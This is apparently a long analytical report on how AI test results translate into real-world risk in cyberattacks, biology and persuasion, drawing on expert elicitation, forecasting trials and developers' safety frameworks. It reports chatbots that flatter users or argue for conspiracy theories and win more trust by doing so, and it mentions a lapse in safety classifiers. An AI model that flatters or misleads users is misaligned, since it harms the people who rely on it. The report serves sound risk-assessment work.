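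Some evidence suggests that people trust an AI more when it tells them what they want to hear. In Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, nearly 4,000 Americans talked with an AI about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Those whose AI argued for the theory rated the AI as more informative and collaborative, and reported more trust in AI, than those whose AI argued against it. Users who choose a chatbot by how much they like it could therefore end up with one that misleads them.

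### Averages and the few people strongly affected

The average persuasive effect is the right measure for an election, because votes add up and it hardly matters whose mind changes, but it is a poor measure when one person can do or suffer serious harm. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, separates persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect, from manipulation, which deceives them. He expects the difficulty of getting attention to limit the power of persuasive AI for now. But the dangers he lists include cults, bad decisions about health, and swindles, which can succeed with only a few victims.

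A trial of ordinary size can't detect rare effects. Suppose that long use of a chatbot moves one person in 10,000 by 50 points out of 100, and everyone else not at all. The average effect is 0.005 points, which is too small for such a trial to distinguish from zero. A group of about 1,050 people, a third of the participants in the eight-week experiment, would have a 10% chance of including even one such person. The leading chatbots had an estimated 121 million daily users in March 2025, according to Chen and colleagues, and one in 10,000 of them is about 12,000 people.

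The calculation shows how much harm could go unnoticed, but it isn't evidence that the harm occurs. The conspiracy experiments come closer to such evidence because they looked at large changes in belief as well as averages. On average, the AI could raise belief in a conspiracy theory as well as lower it, but it produced more large changes when it argued against the theory. Telling participants the truth afterwards reversed the effect of the misleading conversations. Promoting a theory also had little effect on the mock social media posts that participants wrote. These results are some evidence against the idea that a single conversation can turn many people into committed believers. However, participants who get a correction straight away are much better protected than someone who returns to the same chatbot every day.

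Flattery may do more harm to individuals than argument. BNT's *Когато изкуственият интелект се съгласява с нас дори когато грешим* (2026), a Bulgarian report on how chatbots agree with people who are wrong, describes a Stanford study in which people discussed a personal conflict with an overly flattering chatbot. They came away more certain that they were right and less willing to apologise. This could do considerable damage to a friendship or marriage, but no opinion trial would measure it. Restricting models by how well they argue for an assigned side wouldn't help either, because the user supplies the position and the chatbot has no goal of its own.

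It is less clear how often current chatbots do this. The same report covers a test by researchers in Würzburg, who wrote 192 questions in which someone describes selfish, reckless or manipulative behaviour and asks for approval. The chatbots objected in nine out of ten cases, but some agreed with the user when the behaviour was morally ambiguous. The chatbots were at least a year old, and each exchange was a single question and answer, while people in a real conflict may talk to a chatbot for hours.

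The most serious allegations concern violence. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #168* (2026) mentions a lawsuit against OpenAI over the gunman in the Florida State University shooting. A lawsuit establishes only what someone alleges, and even a complete record of the gunman's conversations with the model might not show what he would have done without them. Attributing violence to AI is harder than attributing a cyber attack to it, because investigators of a cyber attack can at least find the commands the model ran.

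Developers hold records of far more conversations than any trial could include, so they are best placed to look for rare effects. They could compare users who later sought help or reported a harm with similar users who didn't. But many outcomes, such as a lost friendship or an emptied bank account, happen outside the chat, and a developer would learn of them only if the user came back and mentioned them.

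## Expert estimates that turn test results into risk

Nobody has measured most of the links between a test score and real harm, so researchers in cyber, biology and persuasion have asked experts to estimate them. The experts' answers differ so much that the choice of expert can affect the risk estimate more than the test result does.

### How researchers ask

Researchers split the harm into steps and ask experts for one number at a time, such as the chance that a gang gets its malware running on a company's network. If they asked how dangerous a model is, they couldn't check or combine the answers. In the procedure that both cyber studies below used, experts answer alone, read each other's answers and reasons, discuss them, and answer again. They don't have to agree, because the researchers combine the final answers mathematically. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also uses expert estimates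 to assess the risks of power plants.

One aim is to put numbers on thresholds that are mostly stated only in words. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) compare AI developers' cyber thresholds. Microsoft's refers to "meaningful uplift", while one set by Magic, a smaller company, is a tenfold fall in an expert's cost of finding unknown flaws or breaking critical infrastructure. Jackson and colleagues propose quantitative thresholds, calculated with Bayesian networks, diagrams of linked probabilities that analysts can update when they learn more about any one step.

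### One step of an attack

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried the method on a single step of a cyberattack. In their scenario, a criminal gang has used a phishing email to get into a large American company and now needs working malware. Professional forecasters had put its chance of success without AI at 25%. Cybersecurity experts then looked at five Cybench capture-the-flag tasks, from easy to hard, and estimated for each one the gang's chance of success if it had an AI model that could solve that task but nothing harder.

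The experts worked in two groups with the same information. Their final answers were close together for the easiest task and far apart for the hardest.

| Fastest human team's time on the task | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28 to 29% | 25.5 to 30% |
| 42 minutes | 35 to 45% | 27 to 28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 32 to 45% | 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 55 to 60% | 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 70 to 75% | 38% |

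Only five people answered for the hardest task, three in Group A and two in Group B. Group A thought that many gangs have limited skills, so a model that solves hard technical problems would help them a lot. Group B thought that flag tasks are isolated puzzles, while real malware has to handle many connected problems at once. Group B also thought that few people have the skill to use a model effectively. That last argument looks weaker now that criminals can download ready-made hacking agents such as ARTEX.

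The experts agreed on what the model could do but disagreed about how much that ability would help a criminal. As Murray and colleagues point out, more capture-the-flag tasks would therefore not settle the disagreement. An uplift study, in which people as skilled as typical gang members try to write malware with and without AI, would be much more useful.

### From a benchmark score to a yearly loss

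*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, published in December 2025, extends the method to nine complete attacks, from amateur phishing to espionage by a leading state. Human experts estimated AI's effect for only one, ransomware against small businesses. The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine took part.

In this scenario, a gang of about ten people breaks into a company with 75 to 250 employees through an unpatched flaw in a system exposed to the internet. It copies the company's data, encrypts the originals and demands a ransom. The researchers first estimated the yearly loss without AI:

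1. They started with about 700 criminal groups that carry out attacks with ransomware supplied by others, and narrowed these down by size, choice of victim and method to 10 gangs.
2. Three rough calculations put the number of attempts per gang at 150, 350 and 400 a year. They settled on 200, giving most weight to the lowest figure.
3. An attempt has to get through nine steps that can fail, with chances of success between 50% and 90% each. Multiplied together, these give 6.4%.
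4. A successful attack costs the victim about $650,000 in recovery. The average ransom adds $165,000, because about 30% of victims pay and those who do pay about $550,000.

With the cost rounded to $0.8 million, the expected loss is 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year.

To add AI, the researchers had to convert a benchmark score into the hardest task a model can solve, although models don't solve tasks in order of difficulty. For BountyBench, a set of real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards, they ranked 47 flaws from easiest to hardest. The best agent they knew of had found numbers 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41, which add up to 113. The numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding 15 would exceed 113, so they treated the agent as able to find the 14 easiest flaws and nothing harder. This is a crude estimate, because the agent had found three harder flaws,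 including the 41st.

They also tied each factor to one of the two benchmarks. BountyBench is a sensible guide to the chance of breaking in. They linked ransom size to Cybench because it includes cryptography, and better encryption might strengthen the gang's position. They concede that ransom size probably has little to do with either benchmark.

The detailed estimates for the case with AI come from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which simulated five experts, such as a malware engineer and a threat analyst. A human expert checked its answers for implausible values. The table shows the product of the factors' most likely values, as in the calculation without AI.

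| Factor | Without AI | Best AI of October 2025 | AI that solves both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
| Loss per success | $0.8 million | $0.9 million | $0.9 million |
| Loss per year | $102 million | about $260 million | about $590 million |

Several factors contribute to the increase. With AI that solves both benchmarks, the chance of success and the number of gangs each roughly double, and gangs attack somewhat more often.

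These single values do not show how uncertain the result is. The researchers also ran a simulation that repeatedly drew a value for each factor from the experts' ranges. For the best AI of October 2025, 90% of the simulated losses fell between $9 million and $1.7 billion a year, about a 200-fold range. For AI that solves both benchmarks, the range was $30 million to $2.9 billion.

Part of that uncertainty exists even without AI, since the number of gangs could be anywhere from 1 to 40. This wouldn't matter much for estimating how many times larger AI makes the loss, but the experts disagree about that multiple too. The human experts expected much larger increases than the simulated experts did, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. The two groups agreed well on the chance of success at each step, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of gangs were up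 to 70% lower.

The other eight scenarios have only simulated estimates. In two of them, AI appears to reduce the expected loss. The researchers partly attribute this to the simulated experts, who thought AI tools would hinder skilled attackers and whose ranges, narrower than those used without AI, left out some of the most expensive outcomes.

The researchers could check their baseline calculation, which excludes AI, against one real figure. If everyone in the business earned as much as these gangs, victims would pay about $600 million in ransoms a year. The recorded total for 2024 was $813 million, so the baseline is plausible, but no such figure exists for checking the effect of AI.

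The estimates are also becoming out of date. Claude Opus 4.6 has since scored 93% on Cybench, so the last column is probably closer to the present than the middle one. The method gives the same estimate for every model that solves both benchmarks, even if some are more capable than others. It also assumes that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI and that defenders don't respond to it.

### Forecasts of the Active Site trial

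In biology, researchers checked some of the experts' estimates against a real result. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results of the Active Site trial were known. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report what share of the novices the respondents expected to complete all three core laboratory tasks.

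| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, median | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists, median | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters, median | 12% | 27% |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. The 27% forecast for people with AI was clearly too high. Only 4 of those 77 people succeeded, so the true rate could be as high as about 13%. The 12% forecast for the internet group was reasonable, because chance alone could explain its difference from the result.

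Virologists did worst, although they knew the most about the work. They may have forgotten how hard these techniques are for a beginner. But only 17 virologists took part, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. When the researchers repeatedly drew random samples from the answers, the three groups kept the same order in more than three-quarters of the draws, which is suggestive, but the order could easily be due to chance.

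The virologists look better on how much AI would help. Dividing each group's two medians gives an expected uplift of 1.3 for virologists, 2 for superforecasters and 2.25 for all forecasters. The virologists came closest to the trial's result of 0.79, though the comparison is rough because the ratio of two medians need not match what any individual expected. The trial showed that forecasters had overestimated how well novices with AI would do, but it was too small to rule out any of these ratios, so it couldn't show that they were wrong about uplift.

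After seeing the results, forecasters expected 7% of the AI group to succeed if someone repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11% in 2030. These forecasts may be too low, because 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that caused participants to fail.

### From laboratory success to an outbreak

Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters for the probability that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. They defined a major outbreak as one that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3%. It rose to 0.7% when forecasters imagined a future trial in which 25% of novices with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 5% of those without.

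A fivefold uplift in the laboratory therefore raised the estimated risk of an outbreak only 2.3-fold. Doubts about the later stages, such as obtaining materials or releasing a virus, lower the risk in the same proportion with and without AI, so they don't explain why the risk rose less than the uplift.

A better explanation is that much of the risk doesn't depend on novices. Laboratory accidents count as human-caused outbreaks, and trained scientists or states could also cause one. Suppose a share s of the risk rises in proportion to novices' success and the rest stays the same. A fivefold rise in success then multiplies the whole risk by 1 + 4s, so a factor of 2.3 means s is about a third. Forecasters also considered a trial in which half the participants succeeded, ten times the 5% rate, and gave a median estimate of 1.3%. That implies s is 0.37, close to the value from the first answer.

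That doesn't prove forecasters reasoned this way. They may instead have been reluctant to move far from their first answer. When they learned the real results, 30 of the 65 who answered again left their outbreak forecast unchanged, 26 lowered it and 9 raised it. The median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

Even a weak connection matters when the harm is this large. If the outbreak killed 100,000 people, a rise from 0.3% to 0.7% would add 400 expected deaths in a year.

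Forecasters disagreed far more about the starting level of risk than about the effect of a trial. The middle half of their first answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Their accuracy in forecasting the trial didn't settle whose outbreak estimates to trust. The 15 people who forecast the trial best gave a median of 0.18%, not far from everyone else's, and the middle half of their answers still covered a 70-fold range.

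### Advertisements against chatbots

In persuasion, whether chatbots or advertisements are the cheaper way to win votes depends on the experts' answers. Chen and colleagues found in an experiment that a campaign video and a conversation with a chatbot were about equally persuasive, each raising support for a policy by about 5 percentage points a month later. But participants had to watch the video and were told to pay attention, so its effect in a real campaign would be smaller.

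The researchers asked 17 academics and campaign practitioners how much of the experimental effect would remain with YouTube advertisements that viewers can't skip. The median estimate among the 12 who replied was 14%, but individual answers ranged from 1% to 60%.

Chen and colleagues used the lowest answer, 1 percent. One percent of 5 points is 0.05 points, or one persuaded voter for every 2,000 views. At $50 per 1,000 views, persuading one voter costs $100. They estimate that persuading one with a chatbot costs $48 to $74, depending on how a campaign recruits people to talk to it, so the chatbot seems cheaper.

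They didn't repeat the comparison with the other answers, but their inputs are enough to do so. If d is the fraction of the video's effect that remains, the cost in dollars per persuaded voter is

0.05 / (0.05 × d) = 1/d

The top 0.05 is the price of one view in dollars, and the bottom 0.05 is the effect in the experiment. Practitioners reported paying $50 in the 2024 election, but Google's figures were between $2.70 and $8.10, so the table shows both.

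| Fraction of the effect that remains | Cost at $50 per 1,000 views | Cost at Google's prices |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (lowest answer) | $100 | $5 to $16 |
| 14% (median) | $7 | $0.39 to $1.16 |
| 60% (highest answer) | $1.70 | $0.09 to $0.27 |

At the experts' median estimate, advertisements cost about a seventh to a tenth as much as chatbots. The chatbot becomes cheaper if the share of the video's effect that remains falls below a threshold of 1.4% to 2.1%, depending on how the campaign recruits people for the chatbot. Only the most pessimistic estimates are that low, and at Google's prices the chatbot isn't cheaper even then.

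Chen and colleagues chose 1% for advertisements because field experiments have often found that campaigns barely change votes, and because experts tend to be overconfident about persuasion. They conclude that chatbots are not yet a much greater threat than ordinary campaigning. The low figure makes that conclusion more cautious, since it makes chatbots look more threatening by comparison. But it is a poor basis for claiming that AI has made votes cheaper to win.

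The chatbot figures also assume that the whole experimental effect carries over to real life. If only 14% of it did, each persuaded voter would cost about $340 to $530. The true fraction may be higher than for advertisements, because someone who chooses to talk to a chatbot is at least paying attention, but nobody asked the experts about this. Even if the whole effect carried over, a chatbot would have to be seven to ten times as persuasive as in the experiment to match advertisements at $7 per persuaded voter. Chatbots using models from late 2025 were only about one and a half times as persuasive on the same immigration policy.

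### Agreement and accuracy

Experts can come to agree without becoming more accurate. In the malware pilot, one member of Group B lowered an estimate for the easiest task from 75% to 30% after the discussion. A member of Group A raised an estimate for the fourth task from 40% to 55% after seeing colleagues' higher answers. Discussion can correct misunderstandings, but here it also helped produce two groups that agreed internally and contradicted each other. If the researchers had run only one group, they would have seen little sign of this disagreement.

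The outbreak forecasts also moved closer together in the second survey. By then, forecasters had seen both the trial results and each other's answers, so it is hard to tell how much of the agreement came from the trial results. Simulated experts agree with each other more than human experts do, possibly because the same model plays all five and their answers are not fully independent.

An expert's confidence is only a modest guide to how close their estimate is to the group's average. Experts in the ransomware study tended to give wider ranges when their best guess was further from that average, but the correlation averaged 0.38 and varied from 0.08 to 0.8 between experts. One expert's estimate with AI was only a third of their estimate without it, apparently because they had overlooked the starting value.

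The best remedy is to ask experts to forecast results that someone will soon measure, then score the forecasts. The few forecasts scored so far have erred in both directions, so moving all expert estimates of AI risk up or all of them down would not correct them. Most forecasters expected AI to help novices in the laboratory more than it did, while AISI expected no model released in 2026 to solve its hardest cyber range, and two did.

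## Whether thresholds can be ordered across the three domains

A government with money for one new safeguard might reasonably ask whether AI will become dangerous first in cyber, biology or persuasion. The answer depends on how close a model's test results are to the threshold in each domain, and on the validity gap in each. If the gaps are uncertain enough, the domain where the model looks closest to the threshold may not be the one where it is actually closest.

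### What triggers a threshold

The leading developers agree most about biology. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets two thresholds for it. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known types of weapon that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches the higher one if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few hundred specialists able to develop a new type. A model reaches the threshold in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) if the help it gives people or groups with low to medium resources adds expected harm "at severe scale". OpenAI compares models' scores on question sets with experts' scores.

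The developers differ more on cyber. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded in August, based on internal tests and expert assessments, that it could not rule out its highest level, Critical, for Astra. Google DeepMind again bases its threshold on added expected harm, here from high-impact attacks.

Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, although Anthropic sorts models into tiers for cyber offence in a separate document written to comply with a California law. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls the lack of a threshold odd but understands the argument that cyber attacks alone are not catastrophic enough. In *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), ai.rud.is points out that cyber has no chapter or rating in Anthropic's report, yet accounts for more of the report's changes than any other subject.

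Two of the developers have moved in opposite directions on persuasion. OpenAI stopped tracking it under its Preparedness Framework in 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists the remaining categories as biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, so no score on a persuasion test can trigger safeguards under the framework. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company instead relies on its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

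A few months later, Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, with severe expected harm as a result. To measure this ability, Google DeepMind (2026) randomly assigns people to explicit steering by a model, non-explicit steering or a baseline without AI, and records what they think and do. The company still describes the threshold as exploratory. Anthropic's policy has no persuasion threshold.

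The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers manipulation. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the code, always includes it, alongside cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. A developer using the template defines tiers for each risk and estimates when its models will reach the next one, so anyone could compare the estimates and order those tiers by expected date.

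But the code leaves developers to define the tiers. A model reaches METR's sample cyber tier if it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that take a typical expert eight hours. GPT-5.5 was nearly perfect on AISI's tasks of that length but took over a simulated company network in only 3 of 10 runs. A developer could therefore report that a model had reached such a tier without knowing whether it could carry out the attacks the tier is meant to represent.

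### The missing common unit

Ranking the domains requires expressing the expected harm in each as a share of that domain's threshold. Developers' safety frameworks rarely make this possible. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, all twelve developers scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and many of their thresholds use words such as "severe" without a way to measure them.

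OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. These figures could serve for both biology and cyber, but comparing the two domains would require converting deaths and injuries into dollars. If the two limits are equally bad, one death or grave injury is equivalent to a loss of roughly $100 million. Using $10 million instead would make every deadly risk count a tenth as much relative to financial losses, which could easily change the order. Persuasion fits neither limit well, because a manipulated election may kill nobody and cause no measurable economic loss.

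### When gaps change the order

Suppose someone solves the problem of units, and test results, taken at face value, put expected harm at 30% of the threshold in cyber, three times the 10% in biology (both numbers are invented).

If test results are 30% in cyber and 10% in biology, and the real-world discount multiplies both by 0.2, the true figures are 6% and 2%. Cyber still leads by a factor of three. An equal discount doesn't change that ratio, but it does affect whether either domain has reached its threshold. If the discount is instead 0.1 in cyber and 0.5 in biology, the true figures are 3% and 5%, and biology leads. Anyone who knows the discounts can still work out the order.

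The domains are hard to order when the gaps are unequal and unknown. If each discount could be anywhere between 0.1 and 0.5, the true figure lies between 3% and 15% for cyber and between 1% and 5% for biology, so either domain could be ahead. This kind of reversal has already appeared within persuasion, where chatbots or advertisements can look cheaper depending on which expert estimate is used.

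### How likely the order is to be right

A simple model gives the chance that the domain that looks closer to its threshold really is closer. First, correct each test result with the best estimate of its discount. Let D be the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two corrected results, and let s₁ and s₂ be the standard deviations of the errors in the logarithms of the two discounts. If the errors are normal, independent and centred on zero, and nothing else indicates which domain is ahead, then

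chance the order is right = Φ(D / √(s₁² + s₂²))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The model uses logarithms because a discount multiplies a result. A gap that is "uncertain by a factor of 2" has a standard deviation of ln 2, or about 0.69, so the truth lies between half and double the best estimate about two-thirds of the time.

Take two invented cases, each with a threefold lead after correction, so that D = ln 3, or about 1.10.

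| | Both gaps uncertain by a factor of 2 | One by a factor of 5, the other by a factor of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| √(s₁² + s₂²) | 0.98 | 1.75 |
| D divided by this | 1.12 | 0.63 |
| Chance the order is right | 87% | 73% |
| Lead needed for a 95% chance | 5-fold | 18-fold |

Guessing would be right half the time, so 73% is slightly closer to a coin toss than to certainty.

Some of the expert estimates are at least this uncertain. The simulated ransomware losses have a 90% range of about 200-fold, which corresponds to a factor of about 5. For the forecasts of a major outbreak, the middle half covers a 200-fold range, which corresponds to a factor of about 50. If two domains had uncertainties of 5 and 50, a threefold lead would put them in the right order only 60% of the time. This is a rough guide, because both ranges include doubts about the level of risk without AI, and disagreement between forecasters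 is not the same as uncertainty about a gap. Even so, assuming a factor of 5 doesn't look pessimistic.

Assuming that the errors are independent may somewhat understate how reliable the order is. Weak elicitation, for example, could lower a model's scores in every domain, and a shared error cancels in the comparison. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the chance of a correct order would rise from 87% to 94% in the first case and from 73% to 78% in the second. But the largest sources of error are probably separate, because a company's defenders, a novice's laboratory skills and a voter's attention are largely unrelated.

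Even a correct ranking of the domains by median estimate can mislead a reader who cares about expected harm, the terms in which Google DeepMind words its thresholds. When errors are normal on a natural-log scale with standard deviation s, expected harm exceeds the median estimate by a factor of exp(s²/2). This factor is 1.27 for a gap uncertain by a factor of 2, and 3.65 for one uncertain by a factor of 5. If the better-understood domain's median estimate is three times the other's, its expected harm is only 3 × 1.27 / 3.65, or 1.04, times as high. The two are practically tied because the poorly understood domain has a small chance of being far more dangerous than its median estimate suggests.

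### From gaps to months and years

Which domain crosses its threshold first also depends on how fast models improve. In cyber, AISI's February 2026 estimate was that the time horizon of the best models doubles every 4.7 months. Suppose real attacks succeed only once that horizon is four times as long as a threshold's designers assumed. Models need two more doublings, so the crossing comes about 9 months later than the test suggests. In general,

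delay = doubling time × log₂(size of the gap)

The same gap would have meant a delay of 16 months at AISI's earlier estimate of 8 months per doubling. The conversion also requires the gap and the trend to be in the same unit. For example, a discount of 0.2 on the success rate of attacks can't be converted into months unless we know how that success rate rises with the time horizon.

In a slow-moving domain, the same gap can last for years. If the relevant ability doubled every two years, a fourfold gap would take four years to close. Persuasion may be slower still on some measures. In the large UK trial, using ten times as much computing power for training added only about 1.6 points to an effect of about 9 points, so doubling the effect through computing power alone would take roughly 400,000 times as much. Other training methods worked better, but even a much more persuasive model might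 not get more people to start a conversation.

Equal gaps no longer cancel when the domains progress at different speeds. Suppose tests suggest that the slow domain will cross its threshold in 6 months and cyber in 12. If the gap is known to be exactly fourfold in both, the order reverses, with cyber crossing after about 21 months and the slow domain after 54.

Uncertainty also costs more time in a slow domain. A gap uncertain by a factor of 2 shifts the crossing by 4.7 months in cyber and by two years in the slow domain. Suppose the corrected estimates are 14 months for cyber and 24 for the slow domain. The chance that cyber really crosses first is then

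Φ(10 / √(4.7² + 24²)) ≈ 66%

Narrowing the uncertainty in the slow domain to a factor of 1.2 would raise the chance to 90%, while doing the same in cyber would leave it at 66%. Anyone who wants to know the order should therefore spend more on measuring the gap in slow domains, even though cyber produces new results every month.

### Why poor rank agreement is worse than a large gap

A large gap between test results and real-world harm is not a problem if it is the same for every model and someone has measured it, because the developer can adjust the test threshold to account for it.

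With poor rank agreement, no test threshold works well. A low one restricts many harmless models, and a high one lets dangerous models through. If test scores and real effects follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r, the chance that the higher-scoring of two models also has the larger real effect is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

For r = 0.7, roughly the agreement between AISI's single tasks and its range, the chance that the higher-scoring of two set-ups also ranks higher on the second measure is about 75%. For r = 0.09, the combined estimate from the petition experiments, the chance is 53%, so a developer who restricted the higher-scoring set-up would do little better than by tossing a coin. With perfect rank agreement the chance is 100%, however large the gap. Both correlations come from small samples, so these percentages are only illustrations.

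Poor rank agreement also limits how well anyone can order the domains for a new model. Suppose researchers know the average discount in cyber exactly, but the discounts of individual models vary around it by a factor of 3. More measurements of old models won't reduce the uncertainty for a new one, so s₁ in the formula can't fall below ln 3 unless researchers learn why the models differ.

### The three domains compared

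The table compares the validity gaps in the three domains. The sizes are real-world discounts, so a smaller number means a larger loss.

| | Cyber | Biology | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.3 to 0.6 from single tasks to multi-stage attacks; about 0.2 from flag tasks to one real campaign | about 0.17 from question sets to the laboratory; unknown after that | 0.05 to 0.09 from an open conversation to covert persuasion in everyday use |
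| Rank agreement | about 0.7 between single tasks and a range (four models) | unknown between question sets and the laboratory; 0 to 0.2 between two question sets (four models) | 0.05 and 0.18 between changing opinions and getting signatures |
| Uncertainty | moderate without defenders, very large with them | very large: 0 to 0.65 for the laboratory alone | moderate for average effects on participants, very large for reach and rare harm |
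| Available criterion | recorded break-ins and losses, but AI's share is unclear | one large laboratory trial, no known attack | field experiments, signatures and donations, but no agreed measure of harm |

The best estimates for cyber and biology, 0.2 and 0.17, measure different things, so they don't cancel even though they are almost equal. The cyber figure compares success rates and covers everything from a flag task to a break-in at a real organisation. The biology figure compares how much AI improves people's results and covers only work in a fully equipped laboratory. The persuasion figure depends heavily on how often a topic comes up in conversation. Putting these numbers into the formula would give a precise-looking answer with no clear meaning.

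Cyber is clearly ahead if the domains are ordered by where AI-enabled attacks have appeared first, which doesn't require test scores. AI has already contributed to documented damage in cyber, but there is no known AI-enabled biological attack. CSIS says cyber threats have arrived faster because whole operations take place online and because AI training favours skills that are easy to check, such as coding.

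The thresholds, however, concern severe harm, and a ransomware attack that destroys one company's databases does far less than hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Cyberattacks could cause thousands of small losses for years before the first AI-enabled biological attack, and that attack could still be the first event in either domain to cause severe harm. Frequent small harms are therefore weak evidence about which domain will reach a severe-harm threshold first.

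A common criterion would help in ordering thresholds across the three domains. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) is a possible starting point because it covers real misuse in cyber, influence operations and biology between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic tries to judge how much AI added to the speed, scale and depth of what people did. But the report includes only misuse of Claude that Anthropic detected, and a faster or larger operation isn't necessarily more harmful, since a propagandist could write ten times as many posts that nobody reads.

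### Do developers need an order?

Many decisions don't require ordering thresholds across domains, because a developer can protect against one risk without knowing whether another is closer. For example, Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. OpenAI responded similarly to Astra's cyber results. It paused internal work with the model wherever that work did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

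The order also matters less because Google DeepMind recommends the same level of security against theft for models that reach its thresholds in biology, cyber or manipulation. Its reasons differ by domain. In biology, some defences are hard to build, but the people a model would help most are unlikely to be able to steal it. In cyber, automated defences and changes in people's behaviour could limit the damage from a stolen model. Harm from manipulation develops more slowly, which gives society time to respond.

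The order matters more when developers and governments decide which risks to track or how to divide a budget. OpenAI weighed persuasion against other risks when it removed persuasion from its framework, and Anthropic made a similar judgement when it left cyber out of its main policy. Severity may justify either decision even if the order in which the thresholds will be crossed is unknown. A government dividing money between network defence and vaccine research faces a similar choice, but it should also consider how much each safeguard would reduce the harm. A more distant threat may deserve money first if it takes ten years to prepare for and a software update can stop the nearer one.

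Safeguards can also change the order. In February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the remaining risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible", and the risk from novel ones as "low" with substantial uncertainty. According to ai.rud.is, the rating for known weapons later worsened because Anthropic discovered it had missed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. An order based only on capability tests would not have reflected this change, because the models had not become more capable.

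### Trends and cautious bounds

Developers might avoid comparing the domains by following the trend in each one separately. If the gap between test results and real-world harm stays constant within a domain, it cancels when they compare one model with the next, so a doubling on the test means a doubling of real-world harm. They could then prepare safeguards wherever progress is fastest, without knowing the size of any gap.

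The gap isn't always constant. In Irregular's tests, the discount from single tasks to multi-stage attacks went from about 0.3 to 0.6 in one model generation, so the trend on single tasks didn't reflect most of the improvement. A trend also doesn't show how close models are to a threshold, and a developer needs at least one reliable estimate of that to predict when they will cross it.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, raise another problem: dangerous abilities could appear at the same time as the less dangerous ones that developers hope will serve as warning signs. This could happen if one advance in training or elicitation improves both. Trends are still useful, and a sharp rise is a good reason to test more often, but a developer can't count on a fixed amount of warning, especially in a domain where models are improving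 as quickly as in cyber.

A developer who distrusts trends can instead use a cautious bound, and act once the high end of the plausible range reaches the threshold. With the same normal errors, a developer who wants only a 5% chance of acting too late should act when

best estimate × f^1.645 ≥ threshold

where f is the factor by which the gap is uncertain. For a factor of 2, this means acting at about a third of the threshold. For a factor of 5, it means acting at about a fourteenth. At a doubling every 4.7 months, the developer would start about 8 months early in the first case and 18 months early in the second. The rule needs no order across domains, and it rightly requires more caution where less is known.

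OpenAI's statement that it "cannot rule out" a Critical level for Astra is a cautious judgement of this type, but it has no published number. OpenAI's 2025 rewrite of its Preparedness Framework left the response to Critical capabilities open, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* was more specific about that response.

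Test results alone can't establish the high end of the range. Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests show only the minimum a model can do. They cite a cyber test on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of one type of flaw, then 71% on a single attempt after researchers gave it better tools. For misuse, they accept that testers could in principle set an upper limit if they are better than attackers at finding dangerous uses. That condition is plausible when the attackers are amateurs, but much harder to meet when the attacker is a state or when anyone can download the model and retrain it.

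Cautious bounds also become impractical when the uncertainty is very large. With a factor of 50, as the outbreak forecasts imply, the developer would have to act at about one six-hundredth of the threshold. Such a rule might restrict nearly every useful model equally, so it couldn't help the developer decide which models need the strongest protection.
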